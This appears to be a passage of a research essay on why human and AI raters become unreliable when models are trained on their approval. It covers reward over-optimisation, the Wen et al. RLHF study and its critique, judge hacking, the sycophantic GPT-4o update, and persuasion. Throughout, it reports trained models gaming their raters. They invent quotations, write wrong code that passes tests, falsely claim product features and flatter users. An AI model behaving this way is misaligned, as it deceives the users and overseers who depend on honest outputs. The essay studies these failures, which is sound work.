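Psychiatrists who know the field and understand the instructions can still want different things from a reply. In Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. They first spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences. Each then independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm. One of the psychiatrists said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and the study had no reference scores to compare theirs with.

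Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or random error. By a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor. Reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities and was 0.269 for all of them together.

The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply sets out the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 92% of the replies a 2. C explained in an interview that, to score high, a reply had to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough for a reply not to present itself as therapy and to suggest professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4. Both positions are defensible in psychiatry,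 so neither expert had made a mistake that more training would correct.

In interviews, the experts showed similar differences on other qualities. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and saw a safe but cold reply as a failure if it made the user close the chat. Expert C put more weight on the user's culture and circumstances, which the raters couldn't see.

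Developers often average raters' scores when they disagree, which makes the scores more stable. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall reliability from 0.269 to 0.525. By the standard formula, an average over nine similar psychiatrists would pass 0.75, which the same guideline calls excellent. But that average would still combine different standards. Jafari and colleagues argue that such an average can match no expert's actual judgement, and that choosing which experts to include then becomes a policy decision.

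Training on comparisons avoids part of the problem, because two psychiatrists will still prefer the same replies if one scores every reply a point lower than the other does. Comparisons don't help much on boundaries, where C gave nearly every reply the same score and so would have little preference between replies that A scored differently.

The study probably overstates how much of the disagreement comes from principle. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have scored the same reply differently a week later. With three raters, one person's habits also have a large effect. Jafari and colleagues say that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but in their own figures it was marginally greater for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. Scores on those replies differed from the raters' average by 0.602 points, compared with 0.598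 for suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for attention-deficit disorder, so the gap between the most and least disputed subjects is modest.

Experts comparing more ordinary professional work agree somewhat more often. For its GDPval benchmark (2025), OpenAI had experienced professionals from 44 occupations compare documents and other work products by AI models and by people, without telling them which was which. The graders, who again judged by professional preference, agreed 71% of the time.

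METR relied on its staff's opinions when it tested AI models on tasks that no program can score. The results appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's researchers, who scored the designs, considered none useful. METR nevertheless described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

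This kind of judgement gets harder as the work improves. Experts can easily agree to reject a hopeless design, but their verdicts on a borderline one depend on where each of them sets the standard for acceptable work. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

Later work shows which research ideas proved fruitful, so waiting might seem to solve the problem. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested this approach in astronomy. AI systems and simpler methods generated research questions from papers published before a cut-off date. Judges then used later papers to decide whether researchers had answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it themselves without resolving it, or ignored it.

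Two people independently labelled 90 items. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Mao blames the categories, since "answered" and "partly addressed" leave a lot of room for interpretation. With only two people, one unusual annotator could also explain the result. Leading AI models agreed with one another much more, at 0.60, but their agreement with the human annotators was at most about 0.26.

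### Why checking can be easier than producing

People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found. For example, someone looking for two numbers that multiply to 8,051 by trying prime numbers in order will reach 83 on the twenty-third attempt. But a rater who is given the answer 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication, without knowing how it was found or trusting the person who found it.

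The advantage depends on what the answer claims. Suppose the answer is instead that 8,053 has no factors other than itself and 1. This is true, but the checker has no pair of numbers to multiply. Someone using the same method has to rule out all 24 primes up to 89, which is as much work as finding the answer.

AI outputs contain both kinds of claim, and a rater can verify a reported problem much more easily than the absence of problems. In the median function example, a rater can confirm the fault by running the code on one list of even length, but no single run can confirm that the function works on every list. A single check also cannot confirm that a program has no security flaw, an argument has no gap or a plan has no better alternative.

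Mathematics has good examples of work that people can check but couldn't produce. Chandra and colleagues note that people with no formal mathematical training have prompted AI agents to solve open problems, and they cite a counterexample to a conjecture about the polynomial equivalent of prime numbers. Finding a counterexample may take great ingenuity, but checking it means testing one case. Programs can also check some full proofs, so a rater doesn't have to.

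The physicists' corrections are further evidence that experts can recognise correct answers they failed to reach. Their own solutions were wrong, but when they had a reason to recheck them, they found the errors and accepted the model's answers. However, they were the people best placed to do this, because they had set the problems and could rework their own calculations.

Grading the physics problems was quick only because someone had already solved them. One problem asks for the Page time of a black string, which is when information starts to come back out of this black hole-like object. A co-author of the paper that the problem builds on needed about a day to work out the answer, but comparing a model's answer with it then took seconds. A rater has no known answer to compare against if nobody has solved the problem.

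A physicist can still look for signs of error. The Page time problem concerns four dimensions, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the earlier paper's formulas for five dimensions. Chandra and colleagues say that an expert would have found some of the weaker models' errors obvious. Claude Opus 5.5 made subtler errors. In one problem, it took its starting data from a relevant paper, although the question specified different data. To catch that, a rater has to compare the calculation with the question in detail.

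Experts can catch a smaller share of errors even when their skill stays the same, because stronger models make fewer of the errors that are easy to catch. Suppose an expert's quick checks find 90% of crude errors and 20% of subtle ones. If 80% of a weak model's wrong answers contain crude errors and the rest contain subtle ones, the expert rejects 76% of its wrong answers. If only 10% of a stronger model's wrong answers contain crude errors, the expert rejects 27%. The false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers the expert accepts, rises from 24% to 73%, although the stronger model may well produce fewer wrong answers in total.

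Raters can also see errors that aren't there, and this becomes more likely as outputs get longer. Suppose an expert checks a correct argument of 40 steps and wrongly objects to each step with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. The expert would accept the whole argument with a probability of 0.98 to the fortieth power, or about 45%, and so would reject more than half of such arguments despite judging individual steps very well. Rechecking each objection would correct many of these mistakes but take more time.

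Some work has few parts that a rater can check. A rater can confirm that a research proposal cites a real paper and describes a feasible experiment, but whether the project is worth doing depends on results that don't exist yet. A reassuring reply to someone in distress may look supportive but, as Expert A pointed out, delay treatment for years. Even an easy check may not settle whether the work is good. Expert C's test for boundaries was whether a reply reminds the user that it comes from an AI, which anyone can see in seconds, but Expert A didn't accept that this was the right test.

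## What happens to ratings when models are trained to earn them

A rater's error rate is measured on a particular set of outputs, and training changes the outputs. Training on ratings reinforces correct answers, but also wrong answers whose errors raters miss. The new outputs contain fewer of the errors that raters catch and more of the ones they miss, so a rater's accuracy can fall even if their ability stays the same.

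A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. On a hard task, 30% of a policy's answers are right, 60% contain an error the rater usually sees, and 10% contain one the rater usually misses. The rater accepts 90% of the right answers, 10% of those with visible errors, and 90% of those with hidden errors. In each round of training, the developer keeps only the accepted answers and trains the policy to produce the same mix of answers.

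| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 30% | 64% | 74% |
| Wrong, visible error | 60% | 14% | 2% |
| Wrong, hidden error | 10% | 21% | 25% |
| Answers the rater accepts | 42% | 79% | 89% |
| Rater's false positive rate | 21% | 58% | 84% |

Training makes the policy much better, but the rater now catches 16% of wrong answers, down from 79% at the start. More rounds won't take accuracy above 75%, because the rater accepts right answers and hidden errors equally often, which keeps their ratio at three to one.

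The result is far worse when right answers are rare. If the policy starts with 1% right answers, 89% visible errors and 10% hidden errors, the same procedure ends with about 9% right answers, and nearly all the rest are wrong answers that the rater accepts. A rater who trains a good policy on an easy task can therefore train a misleading one on a hard task.

### The over-optimisation curve

Researchers first measured this kind of effect carefully with a model in place of human raters, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the rater. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its labels. They then optimised a policy against the small models and scored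 the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the scores from the small models kept rising, while those from the large model rose and then fell.

Two formulas describe the curves. R is the improvement as measured by the large model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original.

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

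In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, so a developer who optimises twice as far as the best point loses the whole gain. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

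Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because training moves the policy towards outputs unlike those in the comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers for this reason in other experiments. Noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for high scores also selects for high noise, but quality never declines. With equal variances, it rises half as much as the score.

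Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. A KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. More capable policies may still be more dangerous to a reward model. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

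*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of data. In its theory, the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, allowing more divergence brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

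This formula implies steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range Aouad and colleagues tested, would raise the gain by only 40%. Their measurements followed the formula closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some settings. The pattern also held when they added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

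None of these experiments tests a rater who is systematically wrong, because in each one another model acts as the rater and its score or verdict counts as the truth. Gao and colleagues named this as their main limitation, since human labellers may choose outputs that only appear to match what they want. In a footnote, they mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

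### People judging a trained policy

Wen and colleagues used their reading questions and programming problems to test whether RLHF makes real people worse at spotting errors. The reading policy, built on Llama-2-7B, chose between two options and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five raters hired through the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged its answers within the 3-minute limit. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had 10 minutes to judge each program.

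Raters judged the policy's outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions in each task. They didn't know which version had written an output, never saw the same question twice, and earned more money for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues trained the programming policy on their two-test reward. They trained the reading policy in two ways, one using a reward model trained on human judgements of arguments about such passages and the other using a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

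| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' overall error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies hardly became more accurate. The raters' error rate of 58.5% on questions with two options was worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Wen and colleagues calculated false positive rates only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so that the rates would be comparable.

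Carelessness doesn't explain the change. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible raters don't explain it either, since error rates rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two reading conditions and for 90% in programming. With only ten programming raters, though, that last result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

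The raters' comments show how the outputs misled them. Before training, the reading policy often made up irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it made up looked plausible. When asked about the effects of moving money to open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic figures, and a rater agreed because of the statistics. The rater could have checked the quotations against the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens (some 3,700 words), it would take most people a quarter of an hour to read.

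Wrong programs from the trained policy often passed all three to five tests a rater wrote, while wrong programs from the original policy typically failed the first test. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In one pair, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original policy's passed 58.3%. The rater found the mistake in the original policy's clearly laid out program but accepted the trained policy's program.

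As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the gold labels. These policies became more accurate, and the raters' false positive rate rose much less than it did with the imperfect reward. This supports the idea that the policies learned to mislead because of the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, argue that the setup was much less ordinary than it seemed. While rerunning the experiment's code, they found that the reward models for the reading task received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, not the story. Without the story, a reward model can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

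The code cut off each story after 482 tokens before giving it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. The policy could therefore usually only guess, and policies trained with the original code gave the same letter in about 98% of their answers. In the programming tasks, the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read.

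Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because it can take in longer texts, and made the policy justify its answer before giving it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

In a further run, they kept the newer model and the other changes but took the full stories away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so having the story clearly matters. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the run did not show reward hacking as they define it. This seems to conflict with their statement that the missing information entirely explains the hacking in the original simulation, since the hacking disappeared while the information was still missing. The newer model or the order of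 reasoning and answer must also have made a difference, and they did not test these separately. Their definition is also narrow, because it would not count a policy that raised its reward while its accuracy stayed flat.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate. They argued that raters with little time can't check a long article against every answer, so a reward model without the article is a realistic stand-in. This is only partly convincing, because the raters in their own study had the passage and could look up a quotation, which the reward model could not. Wen and colleagues also said that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. Chandna and colleagues also object that readers of the paper had no way of knowing about these limits. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs without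 the story, but it leaves the story out of the policy's inputs too, so readers could easily take the omission as shorthand.

The objection concerns how the misleading outputs came about. It doesn't change the finding that raters accepted far more wrong answers from the trained policies, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. But the reading experiment now looks like the case where right answers are rare. The policy could seldom produce them and the reward model couldn't identify them, so training could teach the policy little except how to sound right. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when both models have the information they need, and its 24-point increases shouldn't be taken as typical of RLHF.

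The repaired run also does not show that raters stay reliable under better conditions. It measured the policy's accuracy, and no person judged the 28% of answers that were still wrong. Accuracy and the false positive rate can rise together. In the calculation at the start, the policy goes from 30% to 74% right while the rater gets steadily worse at catching the remaining wrong answers.

The programming result is more reliable because its reward came from running the programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment. Truncated problems may have inflated the effect, but they would presumably have affected the control policy in the same way. That policy, which was trained on all the unit tests, misled raters much less.

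### AI judges under the same pressure

Experiments with AI judges avoid the problem of the missing stories because the judge has all the necessary information. They are also cheap enough to repeat in many versions. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. An AI judge read each problem and solution without seeing the correct answer. The reward was the judge's confidence that the solution was right, with no KL penalty. Wang tried 12 combinations of policy and judge and compared them with policies trained on the correct answers.

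| Source of reward | Policy | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Judge's acceptance, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Correct answers | 1.5B | 61% → 65% | no judge |

These accuracies come from 200 problems that the policies had not trained on. None of the 12 combinations improved by more than 4 points at any stage, while acceptance rose in all 11 where Wang recorded it. On a larger set of 500 problems, the 1.5B policy trained on correct answers gained 5.4 points, so the same recipe could improve it when the reward was right. The smaller policy had no clear gain even with correct answers, so flat accuracy alone is weak evidence about its judges. Its drop in accuracy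 from 33% to 2% under the weakest judge is much harder to explain by a poor recipe.

One problem asked how many pictures three children drew. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge still approved the answer. A person could catch the error by redoing the addition, but might not bother after reading several correct steps.

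Across the 12 combinations, judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start were fooled less by the end. The 7B judge initially accepted 16% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers and 22% of the 1.5B policy's. Late in training it accepted 47% and 54%, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. Wang could not establish whether the judge's own ability or its lead over the policy determines how fast the judge is fooled, a question that matters for human raters facing a policy more capable than they are.

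Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern when a model judged its own answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had to answer GSM8K problems without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds of training on its own verdicts, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Training on correct answers instead did not inflate the acceptance rate in this way.

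The errors also fooled judges that were not used in training. Google's Gemma accepted 76% of the model's wrong answers before training and 92% afterwards. Requiring approval by three judges from different model families still let through 55%, up from 44%. If several raters all judge by how plausible an answer looks, a policy that learns to fool one will tend to fool the others, so adding independent raters may not catch the errors that one misses.

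Zhou also derives a limit on how far acceptance can exceed accuracy. Writing a for the policy's accuracy, the gap is:

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a) × (false positive rate) − a × (share of right answers rejected)

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, because no false positive rate can exceed 1, so a highly accurate policy leaves little room for inflated approval overall. When the model could reason in writing, it was right 84% of the time and the gap after training was only 9 points. But the judge in that setting still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, which matters if the few remaining errors are serious.

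Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review helped most, cutting the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. This works on problems the judge can solve, but a human rater would have to redo the whole task. Changing the training procedure may also help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), accuracy stayed at its peak under debate training instead of declining.

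All of these policies and judges were small by 2026 standards, and the problems were easy for leading models. The experiments show that optimising against an imperfect judge can raise approval without raising accuracy, even when the judge has all the information it needs. They don't measure how large the effect is for people.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case in a deployed product involved users' feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal,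 which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation to check this impression. It released the update based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

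The trial was a poor check on this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and part of the training had rewarded the same thing. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of good advice would probably do well in it. The expert testers instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, and their doubts turned out to be justified.

This episode is evidence that over-optimising approval can happen outside a laboratory, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and reports no test in which it removed the changes one at a time. It also thinks that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases. Humans were able to detect the error, since some people noticed it before release and many more did within days. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change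 its training techniques and the standing instructions it gives the model.

Users who rate advice do so before they have acted on it, a difficulty that raters of finished programs don't face. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a simulated shopping assistant. A language model played a customer who wanted, say, a television with 8K resolution, and chose among three products on the assistant's advice. The customer's utility was −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

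When the assistant was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell below zero. The assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the simulated customer found out what the product was like before rating the advice, satisfaction and utility rose together. Simulated customers may be easier to fool than real ones, but Liang and colleagues also ran a study with people, who were more satisfied and better off with the assistant trained on these informed ratings.

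*Machine Bullshit* (2025) looks at an assistant's language in a similar marketplace. After RLHF, more than 80% of the assistant's responses got the top satisfaction rating, but it also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and technically true statements that mislead. A shopper could check a claim about resolution against the product's specifications, but would find it much harder to say what is wrong with a statement that is vague without being false.

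### Persuasive AI and unsuspecting listeners

The policies in these experiments became convincing through training on approval, but current models are already persuasive when asked to be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' minds about British policy issues in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more.

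The advantage seems to come from making more claims. Without restrictions, the AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the debaters were after extra coaching. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

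Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false hardly correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated with the feeling of having learned a lot, as strongly as accurate ones were. A reward based on how informative or well argued people found a conversation would therefore have done little to discourage false claims.

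But these people were not working as raters. Nobody asked or paid them to find errors, and they were giving opinions on policies that have no gold label. The researchers had also told the AI systems to persuade, which developers don't normally do when they collect ratings. A paid rater with a search engine and instructions to verify each claim would presumably do better, although checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take more than an hour. The study shows how persuasive models can be when listeners take no special care, but it doesn't estimate a trained rater's false positive rate.

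The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. That eases concern about lasting changes in political opinion, but it wouldn't keep persuasion from affecting a training run, because the developer records the rating while the rater is still convinced.

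## When a rating stops carrying information

A rater who accepts more wrong outputs than before can still give useful ratings, as long as they accept right outputs more often still. Bayes' theorem gives the exact condition:

odds after approval = odds before approval × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

The odds are the probability that the output is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Approval is evidence that the output is right when this ratio is above 1, and evidence that it is wrong when the ratio is below 1. At exactly 1, approval gives no information about whether the output is right.

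Suppose half of all outputs are right and the rater accepts 80% of the right ones.

| False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being right after approval | Chance of being right after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.67 | 73% | 22% |
| 48% | 1.67 | 62.5% | 28% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.89 | 47% | 67% |

Wen and colleagues measured false positive rates on programs of close to 30% before training and 48% after, but the 80% here is only an assumption. In the last row, raters approve wrong outputs more often than right ones, so the ratings carry information again, and a developer who knew this could reverse every verdict. Some of the raters in the reading experiment may have done the same. They were wrong about 58.5% of one trained policy's answers. If half of those answers were right, as expected from guessing, the raters' false positive rate was 17 points above their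 true positive rate.

In comparisons, the condition is simply that raters choose the right answer more than half the time.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what the condition means for training. They studied a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. If p is the share of wrong answers and J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, then

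rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η (eta) is the learning rate and σ (sigma) is the spread of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Wrong answers die out when J is above zero and take over when it is below zero. As long as J is positive, a smaller J only makes training slower. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell on either side of J = 0 as predicted.

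The formula assumes that every wrong answer to a prompt has the same chance of approval, so it doesn't apply to the earlier calculation, in which a rater with a J of 69 points left the policy stuck at 75% accuracy. That rater accepted hidden errors as often as right answers, so J was zero for those errors and training couldn't remove them. A high average J isn't enough if the policy can find a kind of error for which J is zero or negative.

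*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a milder version of this with unit tests that accepted too many programs but still had a positive J. Wrong programs did not become more common during training. But in one run, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. These were concentrated in particular tasks, and the average did not show the problem.

### Noise and bias

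The number of labels needed to outweigh random mistakes is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the raters' margin over guessing. When accuracy falls from 75% to 55%, the margin shrinks from 25 points to 5, so the developer needs about 25 times as many labels, though the exact factor depends on the target. For a majority verdict to be right 95% of the time, nine independent raters are enough at 75% accuracy, but about 270 are needed at 55%.

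Training can tolerate a lot of random noise in the reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports the best unit-test scores a model reached when the check behind its reward made random mistakes in both directions. The best score was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 at 30% and 0.851 at 40%. At 50%, where the reward is random, it was still 0.781. Lowering the error rates from 50% to 5% therefore raised the best score by only about 0.11, and the run with 30% noise kept roughly four-fifths of that gain. These scores come from a single random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

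More labels don't help when raters are usually wrong. If each of three independent raters is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 45%, the majority is right about 42.5% of the time, less often than a single rater. A majority of 101 such raters would be right about 16% of the time.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. Majority votes of seven students missed even more.

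Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. Some participants answered yes or no, and groups of nine missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Others gave a probability p, which the researchers corrected with a formula fitted to images whose answers they knew:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

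Here p′ is the corrected probability, β shifts the judgements towards or away from "cancerous", and α makes them more or less extreme. The researchers corrected each person's judgements and then the group's average. Groups then missed only about 9% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of the healthy ones.

A developer who has gold labels can measure a bias and remove much of it. But a policy, unlike blood cells, changes in response to the correction, so a correction fitted to earlier outputs may not suit the errors the policy makes now.

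### Raters who make the same mistakes

These majority calculations assume that raters err independently. If they tend to be wrong about the same outputs, each extra rater adds less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between their errors. Nine AI judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of this kind could never bring the total above 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

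People did better, with ten human labels equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets. The comparison probably overstates how well they did, because the gold label was the majority verdict of 100 people. If most people made the same mistake on an item, that mistake became the gold label. Kohli also drew the ten labels from pooled totals instead of following individual raters, so the estimate would not capture any habits that particular raters share.

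Shared mistakes can also make repeated checking misleading. Suppose half of all outputs are right, and each reviewer approves right outputs 80% of the time, independently of the others. Every reviewer misses the flaw in 30% of wrong outputs and catches it in the other 70%. A single approval raises the chance that an output is right to 73%. If three reviewers approve the same output, a developer who treats them as independent will calculate a chance of 95%. The real figure is 63%, lower than after one approval, because all three reviewers approve every wrong output whose flaw they miss but only about half of the right outputs.

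Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that someone who wrongly assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. In their example, an annotator prefers the longer of two answers and the next reviewers also like length. Another approval doesn't help if it is equally likely whether the label is right or the reviewers share a bias. A new label from someone who hasn't seen the first one, or a final decision by an arbiter, is then more useful. Yang and colleagues built a system that tracks both possibilities together and uses them to choose the next check. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, it lowered the combined cost of mistakes and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking them separately. The gain is modest, and the system needs to know how strong the biases are.

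### When errors become rare

As a policy improves, a rejection becomes weaker evidence of an error even if the rater's skill stays the same. Suppose a rater rejects half of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs.

| | 40% of outputs are wrong | 2% of outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 200 of 400 | 10 of 20 |
| Right outputs rejected | 60 of 600 | 98 of 980 |
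| Share of rejections that are real errors | 77% | 9% |

The same problem occurs in screening for rare diseases. In an example from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. People, including physicians, often guess a figure near 80%.

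When 2% of outputs are wrong, more than nine in ten of the rater's rejections penalise correct outputs. On average, the rejections still push the policy in the right direction, because the rater is five times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one, but progress becomes slow. In Rad and colleagues' model, if the rater sometimes rejects right answers, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth then takes ten times as much training. If the rater never rejects right answers, the share eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², and the same reduction takes about three times as much training.

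The 98 mistaken rejections do more harm if they have something in common. A rater who distrusts unfamiliar methods, for example, would teach the policy to avoid those methods even when they work.

The rater's error rates may also change as errors become rarer. Epping and colleagues found that when cancerous cells were rarer, people missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. Earlier studies found the same in radiology and airport baggage screening. If this carries over to reading AI outputs, which these experiments don't test, a rater who catches half of the errors when 40% of outputs are wrong will catch fewer than half when 2% are.

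### Raters who see only part of the work

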